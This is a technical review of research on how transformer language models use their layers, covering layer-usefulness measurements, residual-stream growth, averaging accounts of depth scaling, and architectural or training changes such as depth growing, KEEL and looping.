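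*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) checks this in more model families, using models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters. The models were given short stories about family relations, each ending just before a word such as "daughter". In every model, the logit lens began to give such words high probability about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The point was consistent within families but differed between them, with Phi-4 the earliest and the Qwen2.5 models the latest. Some of the larger models reached this point in fewer layers when the story was easy. The measure accepts any family word, right or wrong, so it shows when a model has identified the kind of answer needed, not when it has found the answer.

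### Adding depth without adding width

In most of these comparisons, the larger models are wider as well as deeper. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) varied only depth in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. They trained four models with 12 to 32 layers, each with a width of 2,048, on 10 billion tokens each, and tuned the learning rate for each model.

To test a layer, they found the linear map that best predicts its output from its input, replaced the layer with that map, and measured the loss. They counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. The usefulness score is the share of layers that pass:

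usefulness = (number of layers with loss after replacement / normal loss > 1.1) / L

This test is stricter than deletion in that a layer whose operation is necessary but purely linear would fail it, because the map could perform the same operation.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9B | 12 | 100% | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2B | 13 | 81% | 13.65 |
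| 24 | 1.7B | 15 | 63% | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3B | 18 | 56% | 13.47 |

The largest model had 20 more layers than the smallest but only six more effective layers, so the share of layers that were effective fell by almost half. The deeper models predicted text slightly better, but the 32-layer model needed about two and a half times as many parameters to lower perplexity by 2%.

The paper's text says that usefulness fell from 0.75 with 12 layers to 0.53 with 32, but the counts give 1.00 and 0.56. The text may report figures from the wrong experiment, because the paper later gives the same 0.75 and 0.53 for models with 16 and 32 layers that both have 1.2 billion parameters. The share falls with depth in both sets of figures.

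The decline also doesn't depend on the 10% threshold. Muhtar and colleagues compared a 16-layer and a 32-layer model at three thresholds. Converting their scores into numbers of layers gives these results:

| Required rise in loss | Effective layers of 16 | Effective layers of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 23 |
| 10% | 12 | 18 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 |

At every threshold, the deeper model has more effective layers, but they make up a smaller share of its total. Muhtar and colleagues say that layers divide clearly into useful and redundant ones, with very few near the boundary. The division seems less clean in their results, since nine of the 32 layers count as effective at the 5% threshold but not at 20%.

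They report that a score based on the skipping experiment also fell as models got deeper, but this is weaker evidence because the score's formula divides the average effect by the square root of the number of layers. If skipping had the same average effect in both models, the 32-layer model would still score 39% lower than the 12-layer one.

Training may also have favoured the shallow models. All four models trained on 10 billion tokens, which is about 11 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 4 for the largest. Commercial models train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. With more training, the deeper models might have used more of their layers.

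### A boundary and a count can move differently

Hu and colleagues found a roughly constant share and Muhtar and colleagues a falling one, but they measured different things. Effective depth counts every layer before a transition point in the network, however little that layer does. The usefulness score counts the individual layers that pass the 10% test, wherever they are. If the transition comes after layer 7 of 12 in one model and layer 19 of 32 in another, the effective depth ratio is close to 0.6 in both, even if all the layers pass the test in the first model and only half pass in the second.

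Larger models could use a larger share of their layers if each layer changes the hidden state less in a deeper model. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turned the hidden state in several Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it by a similarly large angle in models of every depth, close to a right angle in the 410M model. For the layers in between, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Doubling the depth would therefore roughly halve the average turn and leave the sum of the turns about the same. Deeper Pythia models are also wider, so width may contribute to this trend.

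A fixed 10% threshold can miss contributing layers if a deeper model spreads the same work over more of them. If replacing any layer of a 12-layer model raised the loss by 15%, all 12 would count as effective. If a 24-layer model divided the same work evenly, replacing one of its layers might raise the loss by only 7% or 8%, and none would count. In practice the number of effective layers rose, so the deeper models did not divide their work that evenly. But some of the fall in the share of effective layers could come from layers that still contribute but have dropped below the threshold.

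Width might be another reason for the difference. Muhtar and colleagues held it fixed, while in Qwen2.5 it more than triples from the 1.5B model to the 32B model. Perhaps models can use added layers better when their hidden states can hold more information.

When the number of parameters is fixed, a deeper model has to be narrower, and it can perform worse even if it has more effective layers. In the 1.2B comparison, the 32-layer model had a width of 1,536, while the 16-layer model had a width of 2,048. The deeper model had about 17 effective layers instead of 12, but its average accuracy on two benchmarks was half a point lower. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in models with about 400 million parameters. Going from 16 layers with a width of 1,216 to 32 layers with a width of 896 raised the loss of a standard pre-norm model from 2.759 to 2.782.

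One pair of Qwen2.5 models is evidence against width as the main explanation for the constant share. The 14B and 32B models are equally wide, but the 32B has 16 more layers. If adding layers at a fixed width lowered the share, the 32B should have the lower cosine ratio. Its ratio is higher on all three datasets, at 0.69 against 0.58 on HellaSwag, 0.73 against 0.69 on GSM8K and 0.69 against 0.65 on AIME. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 32B model's individual layers are also larger, but it makes the difference between the measures a more likely source of the conflict than width. Applying the linear-replacement test to the Qwen2.5 family would help settle the question.

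The share also depends on how the layers are connected. Wang and colleagues applied the skipping formula to the last three quarters of their 32-layer models. In the standard pre-norm model, only about 1% of layer pairs had a value above 0.45. About 16% did in a model of the same depth and width whose layers use attention to select from the outputs of all earlier layers. Measurements on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 may therefore be a poor guide to newer models such as Kimi K3, which uses a related design.

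## Why do added layers do similar work?

When a pre-norm model gets deeper, the added layers mostly do more of what the existing ones already did. Researchers have worked out two explanations in detail. In the first, the residual stream's norm grows so large that each new update barely changes its direction, which explains why late layers have little effect. In the second, many layers compute rough, independent versions of the same correction, and adding layers still lowers the loss because their errors partly cancel.

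### The residual stream outgrows its updates

A pre-norm model normalises each block's input but not the residual stream itself, so late layers may add vectors of ordinary size to a stream whose norm is very large.

Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1, and each update is perpendicular to the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, each update raises the squared length by 1, and it turns the stream by

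angle = arctan(1 / length of the stream)

| Squared length before the update | Length | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 27° |
| 16 | 4 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 7° |

Once the squared length is 64, the next block receives almost the same input whether or not the previous layer ran.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that this growth pushes late layers towards the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The proof tracks the variance of the hidden state, which is the state's squared length divided by its width if its values average zero. In the example above, the variance grows linearly with depth.

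The proof assumes that hidden states and weights are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. For simplicity, it also assumes that the weights have the same spread in every layer and that attention weighs all tokens about equally. Trained models violate the independence assumption because training adapts each layer's weights to the hidden states it receives.

If σₗ is the standard deviation of the stream before layer l, and the constants equal 1, the proof arrives at

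σ²ₗ₊₁ = σ²ₗ × (1 + 1/σₗ)

Sun and colleagues conclude from this that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. They call the growth exponential in the abstract, but that is only the upper limit, and the formula implies much slower, roughly quadratic growth. It adds σₗ to the variance at each layer, which raises σ by about 0.5. Starting from 1, the variance would reach about 1,000 after 64 layers, whereas doubling at every layer would take it past 10¹⁹.

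Suppose each layer adds an update of length 1 to the residual stream. If the updates are unrelated to the stream, as the independence assumption implies, the stream's squared length grows linearly with depth. Quadratic growth requires updates that point partly along the stream. Exponential growth would require updates that get larger from layer to layer, because n updates of length 1 can lengthen the stream by at most n.

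The growth rate matters for the next step, which limits how strongly a small change to the first layer's input x₁ can affect the last layer's output y:

‖∂y/∂x₁‖ ≤ product over all layers of (1 + A/σₗ + B/σ²ₗ)

A and B depend on the weights and the model's dimensions. In each factor, the 1 comes from passing the input on unchanged, and the other terms limit what the layer can add. If the variance grows exponentially, these terms shrink so fast that the product stays below a fixed number, however many layers the model has. If the variance grows linearly, A/σₗ shrinks only as 1/√l, and the product has no fixed limit.

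The theorem therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the abstract. Any steady growth brings each late layer closer to the identity, but only much faster growth, such as exponential, would keep the combined effect of all the late layers within a fixed limit.

The measurements confirm that the variance grows with depth but don't establish the rate. In a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, Sun and colleagues found that the variance in the early layers stayed fairly stable during training. In the deeper layers it rose after about 2,000 steps, reaching 175 in the last layer. The model has only about a dozen layers, so either quadratic or exponential growth could produce that value.

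Muhtar and colleagues provide a cleaner test, with models that range from 12 to 32 layers but have the same width. The variance after the last layer rose with depth, which they describe as sub-exponential growth, and the layers of the deeper models were closer to the identity function.

Late layers can learn to produce larger outputs, so growth doesn't have to make them weak. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reports that layer outputs get larger in practice.

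Growth may not fully explain why late layers are weak. Sun and colleagues trained better models by scaling down each block's normalised input, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this change did not improve how models use depth on any of three diagnostics.

### Three ways to use more layers

If late layers only approached the identity, adding more of them would bring almost nothing. To explain why deeper models still predict better, Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could use its depth:

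- **Composition.** Each layer builds on the results of earlier ones, so a deeper model can compute things that a shallower one can't. Simple inputs should stop changing early, and models of different depths should match at the same layer number.
- **Discretised smooth change.** The hidden state follows a smooth path, and each layer is one straight step along it. More layers mean smaller steps that fit the path more closely, as a polygon with more sides fits a circle. Neighbouring updates should point in similar directions.
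- **Averaging.** Many layers make the same kind of correction, each with its own error. More layers mean that more of the error cancels. Neighbouring updates should have little in common beyond the small correction they share.

To tell these explanations apart, Liu and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia models. In the 410M model, the tokens fell into two groups. For 99.6% of them, each middle layer turned the hidden state by a similar angle, roughly 26 degrees. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of their documents. If the layers worked by composition, tokens would be expected to stop changing at different layers, depending on how difficult each token is.

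In Pythia, doubling the depth roughly halves how far a middle layer turns the state on average, as both smooth change and averaging predict. But the angle between successive updates was large, which supports averaging over smooth change. Qwen2.5 and OPT, an older family from Meta, gave similar results, except that OPT's last layer turned the state less.

These angles measure how far each layer moves the hidden state, but not what the layer computes. Two layers could each turn the state by 26 degrees while one identifies a city and the next looks up its country. The evidence against composition is therefore indirect, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot reveal what individual layers do.

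### Why averaging makes part of the loss proportional to 1/depth

Suppose a model has ℓ layers and each supplies 1/ℓ of a needed correction. Let eᵢ be the error in layer i's version of the correction. The error in the final hidden state is then the average

E = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₗ) / ℓ

If the errors are independent, average zero and have a mean squared size of s², then the products of different errors cancel on average. Only the ℓ squared terms remain:

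average of ‖E‖² = ℓ × s² / ℓ² = s² / ℓ

The typical distance from the ideal final state therefore shrinks as 1/√ℓ. At the ideal state the loss is at its minimum, so for small errors it rises with the square of the distance:

extra loss ≈ k × ‖E‖² ≈ k × s² / ℓ

where k measures how steeply the loss rises. Doubling the number of layers halves this part of the loss.

This result assumes that the layers' errors are independent. If the layers share a fraction r of their squared error, the squared error of their average is s² × (r + (1 − r)/ℓ). With r = 0.1, going from 16 to 32 layers lowers the squared error by 18%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent, and it stays above a tenth of s² however many layers are added.

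Liu and colleagues looked for such a term in the losses of real models. They split the loss into separate parts for width m, depth ℓ and the number of training tokens D:

loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited width, depth and data, because text is never fully predictable. The data came from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in many sizes to study how loss depends on model size and data. After excluding the 40 points with the highest losses, they had 203 left and obtained these exponents:

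| Part of the loss | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| Width (α) | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Depth (β) | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Data (γ) | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The formula's predictions were off by about 0.4% on average, including on data points not used to fit it. When Liu and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which change the state's direction far more than the others do, the depth exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2.

These values agree with an exponent of 1, but the depth exponent is the least certain of the three. Liu and colleagues also refitted the formula to 200 random resamplings of the data, and the resulting depth exponents averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. These exponents should scatter around the original estimate of 1.2, so the mismatch suggests that the result depends partly on how the fitting procedure ran.

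### What doubling the depth buys

Liu and colleagues stress that doubling the depth halves only one source of error. In a follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fixed the depth exponent at 1 and estimated b for Pythia at 7.26 ± 1.11. The table shows what this estimate implies. A loss reduction of 0.23 lowers perplexity by about 20%, and one of 0.06 by about 6%.

| Layers | Depth part of the loss | Reduction from the last doubling |
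|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.45 | |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Liu and Gore also calculate that when developers divide their computing budget optimally, the parts of the loss above L₀ due to data, width and depth are in the ratio 3:2:1. Depth then accounts for a sixth of this loss, and doubling the depth halves that part, which reduces the loss above L₀ by about 8%. Doubling the depth also roughly doubles the number of parameters. By the same formula, using those extra parameters to increase width and depth in proportion would reduce the loss above L₀ by about 10%. Putting them all into depth is therefore only somewhat less efficient.

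### Toy networks with a known answer

Nobody knows whether the ideal computation for predicting text follows a smooth path, so Liu and colleagues built small networks in which they could control whether it did. A 128-layer "teacher" network with fixed random weights turned random inputs into output probabilities. "Student" networks with 6 to 48 layers then learned to reproduce those probabilities. All the networks had residual connections and feed-forward blocks but no attention, and the teacher and students were equally wide, so only depth limited the students.

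In one version, every teacher layer had the same weights, so the hidden state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the state moved more like a random walk.

Theory predicts that the loss falls faster with depth for a smooth path than for a random walk. On a smooth path, a student with ℓ layers takes steps of length 1/ℓ, and each step has an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, ℓ of them add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss depends on the square of this total, so it falls as 1/ℓ³, and doubling the depth would cut the depth part of the loss to an eighth. A random walk has no smooth curve to approximate, so the student can only reduce its error by averaging, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

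The experiments matched both predictions. With the smooth teacher, the exponent approached 3 by the end of training, and with the random one it stayed near 1. Liu and colleagues then gave each student layer two feed-forward blocks in sequence, arranged to follow a curve more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher and left it near 1 for the random one.

The random teacher's students also resembled language models internally. Their layers turned the hidden state by similar angles, the angle was inversely proportional to depth, and neighbouring updates were nearly perpendicular. The near-perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring updates in the smooth teacher's students were also far from parallel, though closer to it.

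The smooth teacher could also produce an exponent near 1, both early in training and when its output probabilities were sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues attribute the second case to slow learning, since those students were still improving when training ended. Language models often have to learn sharply peaked probabilities too, for instance when only one token can complete a name, so an exponent near 1 in a language model could come from incomplete training on a smooth path. Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely because their formula accounts for limited training in a separate term, but that argument holds only if training and depth affect the loss separately.

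### Does the loss really split this way?

Liu and colleagues based the split into separate width, depth and data terms on earlier theory and findings, and judged it by how well it fitted, rather than deriving it from first principles. They expect terms that combine width and depth to matter less in large models, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent. In some rival theories, the power laws in the loss come from the statistics of language, such as how much rarer some patterns are than others, rather than from the way layers work.

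The effects of width and depth are also hard to separate because developers usually increase them together. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as width to the power 0.67. Liu and Gore could not separate the two in Farseer, another model family, because its width is exactly proportional to its depth. When they let the exponents vary for Pythia, they got a depth exponent of 0.97 ± 0.20, but they fitted the width and depth terms to only six models.

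If width and depth both have an exponent of 1, the best depth for a given number of parameters should grow as the 1/3 power of that number. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models in 152 shapes and found a power of 0.46, which favours deeper models. These models had only 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues would expect their own formula to be less accurate at those sizes.

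The models that Muhtar and colleagues trained differ only in depth, so they allow a more direct check. Going from 12 to 32 layers lowered their loss by 0.018. With Pythia's value of b, the formula predicts a drop of 7.26 × (1/12 − 1/32), or 0.38, about 20 times as much.

The value of b can differ between model families, but Liu and Gore found only modest differences between the families they fitted. A more likely reason is the short training, which may have put the deeper models at a disadvantage. In that case, how much depth helps depends on the amount of training, and the formula holds only for well-trained models. Training the same four models on far more text would test this.

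The formula also predicts that more depth always helps, if only slightly. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), a paper on a new way to combine layers' outputs, ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512. The cause may be difficulty in training very deep networks rather than a limit on what their layers could compute. Either way, the 1/depth law doesn't hold at every depth for standard models.

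### Averaging within groups of layers

Averaging and composition can occur in the same model. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form functional groups. The first group might join word pieces, the second retrieve facts and the third choose the next token. Layers within a group would average out one another's errors, while each group would build on the output of the previous one. Making the model deeper would enlarge these groups without adding new ones.

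The loss would fall with the same exponent if the layers formed several groups, each doing one step of reasoning. If a model with ℓ layers has g groups of equal size, each group has ℓ/g layers and a squared error proportional to g/ℓ. For any fixed number of groups, the total error still falls as 1/ℓ. The exponent therefore can't be used to tell whether a model has one large group or ten steps of reasoning, each spread over several layers.

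If groups of layers widen as models get deeper, that would also explain why layers in small and large models match at equal relative depth, as Csordás and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B. Such groups fit the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed, and Liu and colleagues saw two such groups when they traced how Pythia 12B recalls a fact. This version of the averaging account fits the evidence best, because a model made of one uniform group could hardly have layers that specialise by depth.

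### How small updates lead to averaging

The averaging account grew out of research on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the sum that a residual network computes. With two layers f₁ and f₂ and an input y₀, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a network with two layers and residual connections, the input can reach the output through neither layer, either one, or both, which makes four paths. With n layers there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one layer leaves half of them intact. An older network without residual connections has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

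Veit and colleagues deleted modules from a network with 54 residual modules, each a small stack of layers. Deleting almost any single module made no noticeable difference, while deleting any layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more modules, just as it does when models are removed from an ensemble (a set of models whose predictions are combined).

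"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" also reports that nearly all the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. A network that trained with a random 23 of its 54 modules at each step did as well as one that always used all 54. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports this view with networks that run several functions side by side in each block. One with 14 layers and ten parallel functions per block had an error rate of 6.42%, compared with 6.37% for an ordinary 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. But a version with 8 layers and 23 parallel functions did worse, at 7.37%, so parallel functions could not replace depth entirely.

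The paths share layers and train together, so they are not independent models. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) showed that short paths dominate at first and longer ones gain importance as training proceeds.

The formula for two layers also connects averaging with the growth of the residual stream. Suppose f₁ turns the stream by only a few degrees. After normalisation, f₂ then receives almost the same input as it would without f₁, so

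y₂ ≈ y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀)

When the residual stream is long relative to the updates that layers add to it, the update from one layer, f₁, barely changes the input to the next layer, f₂. The two layers then work almost in parallel, and f₂ can hardly build on what f₁ added. The longer the stream is relative to the updates, the harder it becomes for neighbouring layers to compose their results, though they can still average them.

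But growth alone doesn't explain the Pythia measurements. If the updates were perpendicular to the stream and equal in size, layer n would turn the stream by roughly 1/√n, and the average turn over L layers would be about 2/√L. Doubling the depth would then reduce the average turn by about 30%, whereas in Pythia it fell by roughly half. Later layers would also turn the stream less than earlier ones in the same model, but Pythia's middle layers all turned it by similar angles, and most of the change in the stream's length came from the first and last layers.

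Something else must therefore make each layer's update smaller in deeper models. Liu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may themselves favour averaging over composition, and that the path to a text prediction may not be smooth enough to divide into small steps. They tested the second idea only in their toy networks, where they chose whether to build in the smoothness.

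## Can training or architecture make later layers do more?

Training can make later layers do more, at least in small models. Researchers did this in a 24-layer model by adding the layers gradually during training, without changing the model's design. Depth therefore doesn't inevitably make late layers weak. But models that use more of their depth are not always better, and nearly all the direct measurements come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

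In an ordinary pre-norm model, each attention or feed-forward block F turns the hidden state h into

h′ = h + F(Norm(h))

### Shrinking the input to late layers

Sun and colleagues, who blamed weak late layers on the growth of the residual stream, proposed a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling. It divides the normalised input by the square root of the layer's number, l:

h′ = h + F(Norm(h) / √l)

Layer 64 then receives an input one-eighth as long as usual. This slows the growth of the stream. Sun and colleagues attributed their models' better results to stronger later layers. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small model trained with the method, gives the same rationale.

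*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports the opposite for models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Models with LayerNorm Scaling did more of their computation in early layers than ordinary models did, and reached their best accuracy on a reasoning task at an earlier layer.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. In the earlier example with updates of length 1, layer 64 would turn a stream of length 8 by about 7 degrees. If a block's output shrinks in proportion to its input, LayerNorm Scaling cuts the stream's length to about 2.4 and layer 64's update to 0.125, so the layer turns the stream by only 3 degrees. Training can compensate by enlarging the weights of late layers, so the outcome may depend on the training recipe.

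LayerNorm Scaling had a mixed effect on accuracy. In the 1.7B model, it raised the average score on a set of simple reasoning tasks from 34.8% to 44.4% but lowered the score on math word problems from 13.8% to 11.0%. *LayerRoPE* reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the best learning rate for each depth. This also counts against the method, because a remedy for weak late layers should help most in very deep models.

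### Growing a model from the middle

Depth growing changes the order of training but not the layer equation. The model starts with four layers. After each stage of training, the method copies four existing layers into the middle of the stack, and the copies then train separately from the originals.

Two versions differ in which layers they copy. Suppose the model has eight layers and is about to grow to twelve:

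- **MIDAS** copies the block of four just before the middle. The new order is 1–4, 1–4, 5–8.
- **LIDAS** copies the four layers around the exact middle. The new order is 1–6, 3–6, 7–8.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compares both with ordinary training, using three diagnostics:

- **Depth score:** the average layer number, with each layer weighted by how much skipping it changes later layers' work on later tokens. If skipping layer 5 had an effect of 3, skipping layer 15 had an effect of 1, and no other layer mattered, the score would be 7.5.
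- **Top-5 overlap:** the same measure as in the Qwen2.5 tests, but read with a tuned lens instead of the logit lens.
- **Early-exit accuracy:** how well the model would do if it answered from each layer, again using a tuned lens. The task was to track variables through a series of assignments, such as a = 3, b = 8, c = a.

All three suggested that the grown 1.7B models used their late layers more than the ordinary model did. The ordinary model reached its final accuracy on the variable task by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

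Loss hardly changed, but reasoning scores improved. MIDAS scored 40.9% on the simple reasoning tasks and LIDAS 47.3%, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary model. On math word problems they scored 16.1% and 18.6%, compared with the ordinary model's 13.8%. Training was about 1.29 times as fast, because the early stages had fewer layers. The gains were less consistent at 360 million parameters, where MIDAS scored slightly below the ordinary model on the simple reasoning tasks.

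This is the best evidence that late layers are weak partly because of training. The finished models have the same design, depth and training data as the ordinary model, so neither the pre-norm equation nor the number of layers can explain the difference.

The copied blocks in the MIDAS model seem to keep a common structure and repeat similar computations. In the middle of the model, the third layer of each four-layer block drew directly on the outputs of almost all earlier layers. Swapping whole blocks did relatively little harm, but reversing four layers that straddled two blocks caused a large drop in accuracy. In an ordinary model, reversing late layers had comparatively little effect.

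### Normalising the running sum

The original transformer used a design called post-norm, which normalises the stream itself after each addition:

h′ = Norm(h + F(h))

Post-norm keeps the stream from outgrowing its updates, but it weakens both the early layers' contributions and their training signal. If the stream h and the update F(h) are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their sum is √2 times as long as either. Normalisation then shrinks the earlier blocks' contributions by a factor of √2. After 64 blocks, the first contribution has shrunk by a factor of about 4 billion, and so has the training signal that reaches the first layer through the stream. In the experiments with *LayerRoPE*, ordinary post-norm training failed from 192 layers onward.

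KEEL, the design by Chen and Wei, multiplies the old stream by a large number α before adding the update:

h′ = Norm(αh + F(Norm(h)))

They set α to the total number of attention and feed-forward blocks. With 64 blocks, the same calculation gives a total shrinkage of less than 1%. However, each block's output starts out about 1/64 as long as the stream it joins, so every layer has a small effect until training increases it.

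Chen and Wei count attention and feed-forward blocks as separate layers, so their "512-layer" model has 256 layers in the usual sense. It has 3 billion parameters, was trained on 250 billion tokens, and averaged 55.5 on 14 benchmarks. A pre-norm model of the same shape averaged 52.3, and a wider one with a quarter of the layers averaged 52.2. On GSM8K, the three models scored 43.8, 38.1 and 35.3, respectively.

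Part of the gain comes from faster learning rather than from the design's use of depth, because KEEL benefited more than pre-norm from a high learning rate. KEEL led by only one point at the lowest of three learning rates and by 3.2 points at the highest.

Chen and Wei measured depth use by deleting layers. KEEL differed from the pre-norm model mainly in the shallow layers, where deletions reduced its performance more. By this test, KEEL made its early layers less redundant, but there was no sign of stronger late layers.

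Their pre-norm models also kept improving with depth, from an average score of 54.3 with 256 layers to 57.9 with 512. The lack of improvement beyond 256 layers in the *LayerRoPE* experiments is therefore not a general limit of pre-norm. KEEL scored higher at both depths, with 58.1 and 60.9.

### Making each layer's computation sparser

Muhtar and colleagues, who found that the share of effective layers fell as they added layers at a fixed width, also tested ways to raise it. They group these under sparsity, meaning that fewer weights, tokens or independent paths contribute to each update:

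- **Weight decay** pushes weights towards zero during training.
- **Longer training inputs** lead attention to give most tokens almost no weight.
- **Shared keys and values** let several attention heads use the same stored vectors, which reduces the number of independent paths.
- **Mixture-of-experts** layers use only a few of their feed-forward blocks for each token.

The table shows the usefulness score, which is the share of layers that pass the linear-replacement test. The first three rows are for 1.2B models, and the last row compares models that use about 1 billion parameters per token.

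| Change | Usefulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 | 0.75 → 0.81 | 15.63 → 14.83 |
| Training inputs from 256 to 2,048 tokens | 0.69 → 0.81 | 18.51 → 14.51 |
| Keys and values shared by 16 heads | 0.81 → 0.87 | 14.52 → 14.47 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 0.81 → 0.94 | 14.52 → 13.82 |

In a 16-layer model, one layer is worth about 0.06, so each change made only one or two more layers effective.

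The mixture-of-experts result is the largest but the hardest to interpret. That model stores 7 billion parameters in total, which could explain its lower perplexity. Since different tokens use different experts, a single linear map may also approximate such a layer poorly even if the layer does no more than an ordinary one. However, a score based on skipping layers also rose, from 0.31 to 0.34, which suggests the improvement isn't only an artifact of the linear-map test.

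Muhtar and colleagues argue that sparsity works by slowing the growth of the residual stream. Slower growth can help, but it isn't enough by itself. Each change reduced the variance of the final hidden states, but lower variance didn't always mean more effective layers. Raising weight decay to 1.0 reduced variance further, yet usefulness fell to 0.69. Training on inputs of 8,192 tokens had a similar effect, lowering usefulness to 0.75.

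They then combined the changes in a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. Longer inputs raised its usefulness score from 0.53 to 0.59, and adding stronger weight decay raised it to 0.63. Adding both shared keys and values and mixture-of-experts layers raised it to 0.75, which corresponds to 24 effective layers, up from 17 at the start. Average accuracy on two benchmarks rose by 4.6 points, to 44.1%, and more than half of that gain came with the last step.

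The final share of 0.75 equals that of the plain 16-layer model, so with these changes, doubling the depth did not reduce the share of layers the model used. Developers of large models already use most of these techniques, so the decline in practice may be smaller than the one Muhtar and colleagues measured in plain models.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model runs the same layers several times in one forward pass. If it stores K layers and runs them R times, each token passes through K × R layers. The update equation can stay the same, but late passes use the same weights as early ones, so whatever a layer learns for an early pass is also available later. An ordinary model would have to learn it separately in each layer.

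Csordás and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with MoEUT, a looped model with mixture-of-experts layers. Both had 244 million parameters and trained on generated math problems, learning to predict either the questions and answers or only the answers. The table shows accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

| Model | Questions and answers | Answers only |
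|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Csordás and colleagues replaced hidden states with an uninformative average and found that MoEUT used more of its layers than the ordinary model, even when MoEUT had learned to predict the questions. In that case its accuracy was lower, so using more layers didn't guarantee better results. They suggest that predicting questions takes up capacity because the questions are largely random. They ran the depth test on only four examples and call this part of their work exploratory.

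*From Growing to Looping* (2026) provides a larger comparison. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues trained models of the same width on the same data, about 400 billion tokens. The ordinary 24-layer model has 1.7 billion parameters. Fact recall is an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the last two columns show accuracy. The scores for the ordinary and grown models differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a separate evaluation.

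| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Loss | Fact recall | Math word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Grown (LIDAS) | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Looped, all 12 twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Looped, middle 4 four times | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
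| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |
| Looped, all 4 six times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |

Kapl and colleagues applied the three depth diagnostics to two of the looped models, the one that repeats its middle four layers and the one that repeats all four. Both relied on late layers about as much as the grown model and much more than the ordinary one. Their residual streams also grew more slowly.

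But both looped models had a higher loss than the ordinary 24-layer model and did much worse on math word problems. Looping improved every score when the model had four stored layers, but when it had twelve, looping helped with simple reasoning and raised the loss. A looped model can therefore use its late layers heavily and still have too few stored parameters to hold enough knowledge or do enough computation. Depth growing avoids this trade-off because the copied layers can become different from one another.

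Grown models can also benefit from looping after training. Repeating a block of four middle layers as much as doubled LIDAS's accuracy on a word-copying task, even though it had never been trained with loops. One extra pass gave most of the gain, and more than two often lowered accuracy. Looping rarely helped the ordinary model. When Kapl and colleagues included one extra pass in the last stage of training, GSM8K scores rose from 13.3% to 17.4% for LIDAS and from 10.6% to 12.6% for the ordinary model. *UpLoop* (2026) instead uses depth growing to prepare a model for looping.

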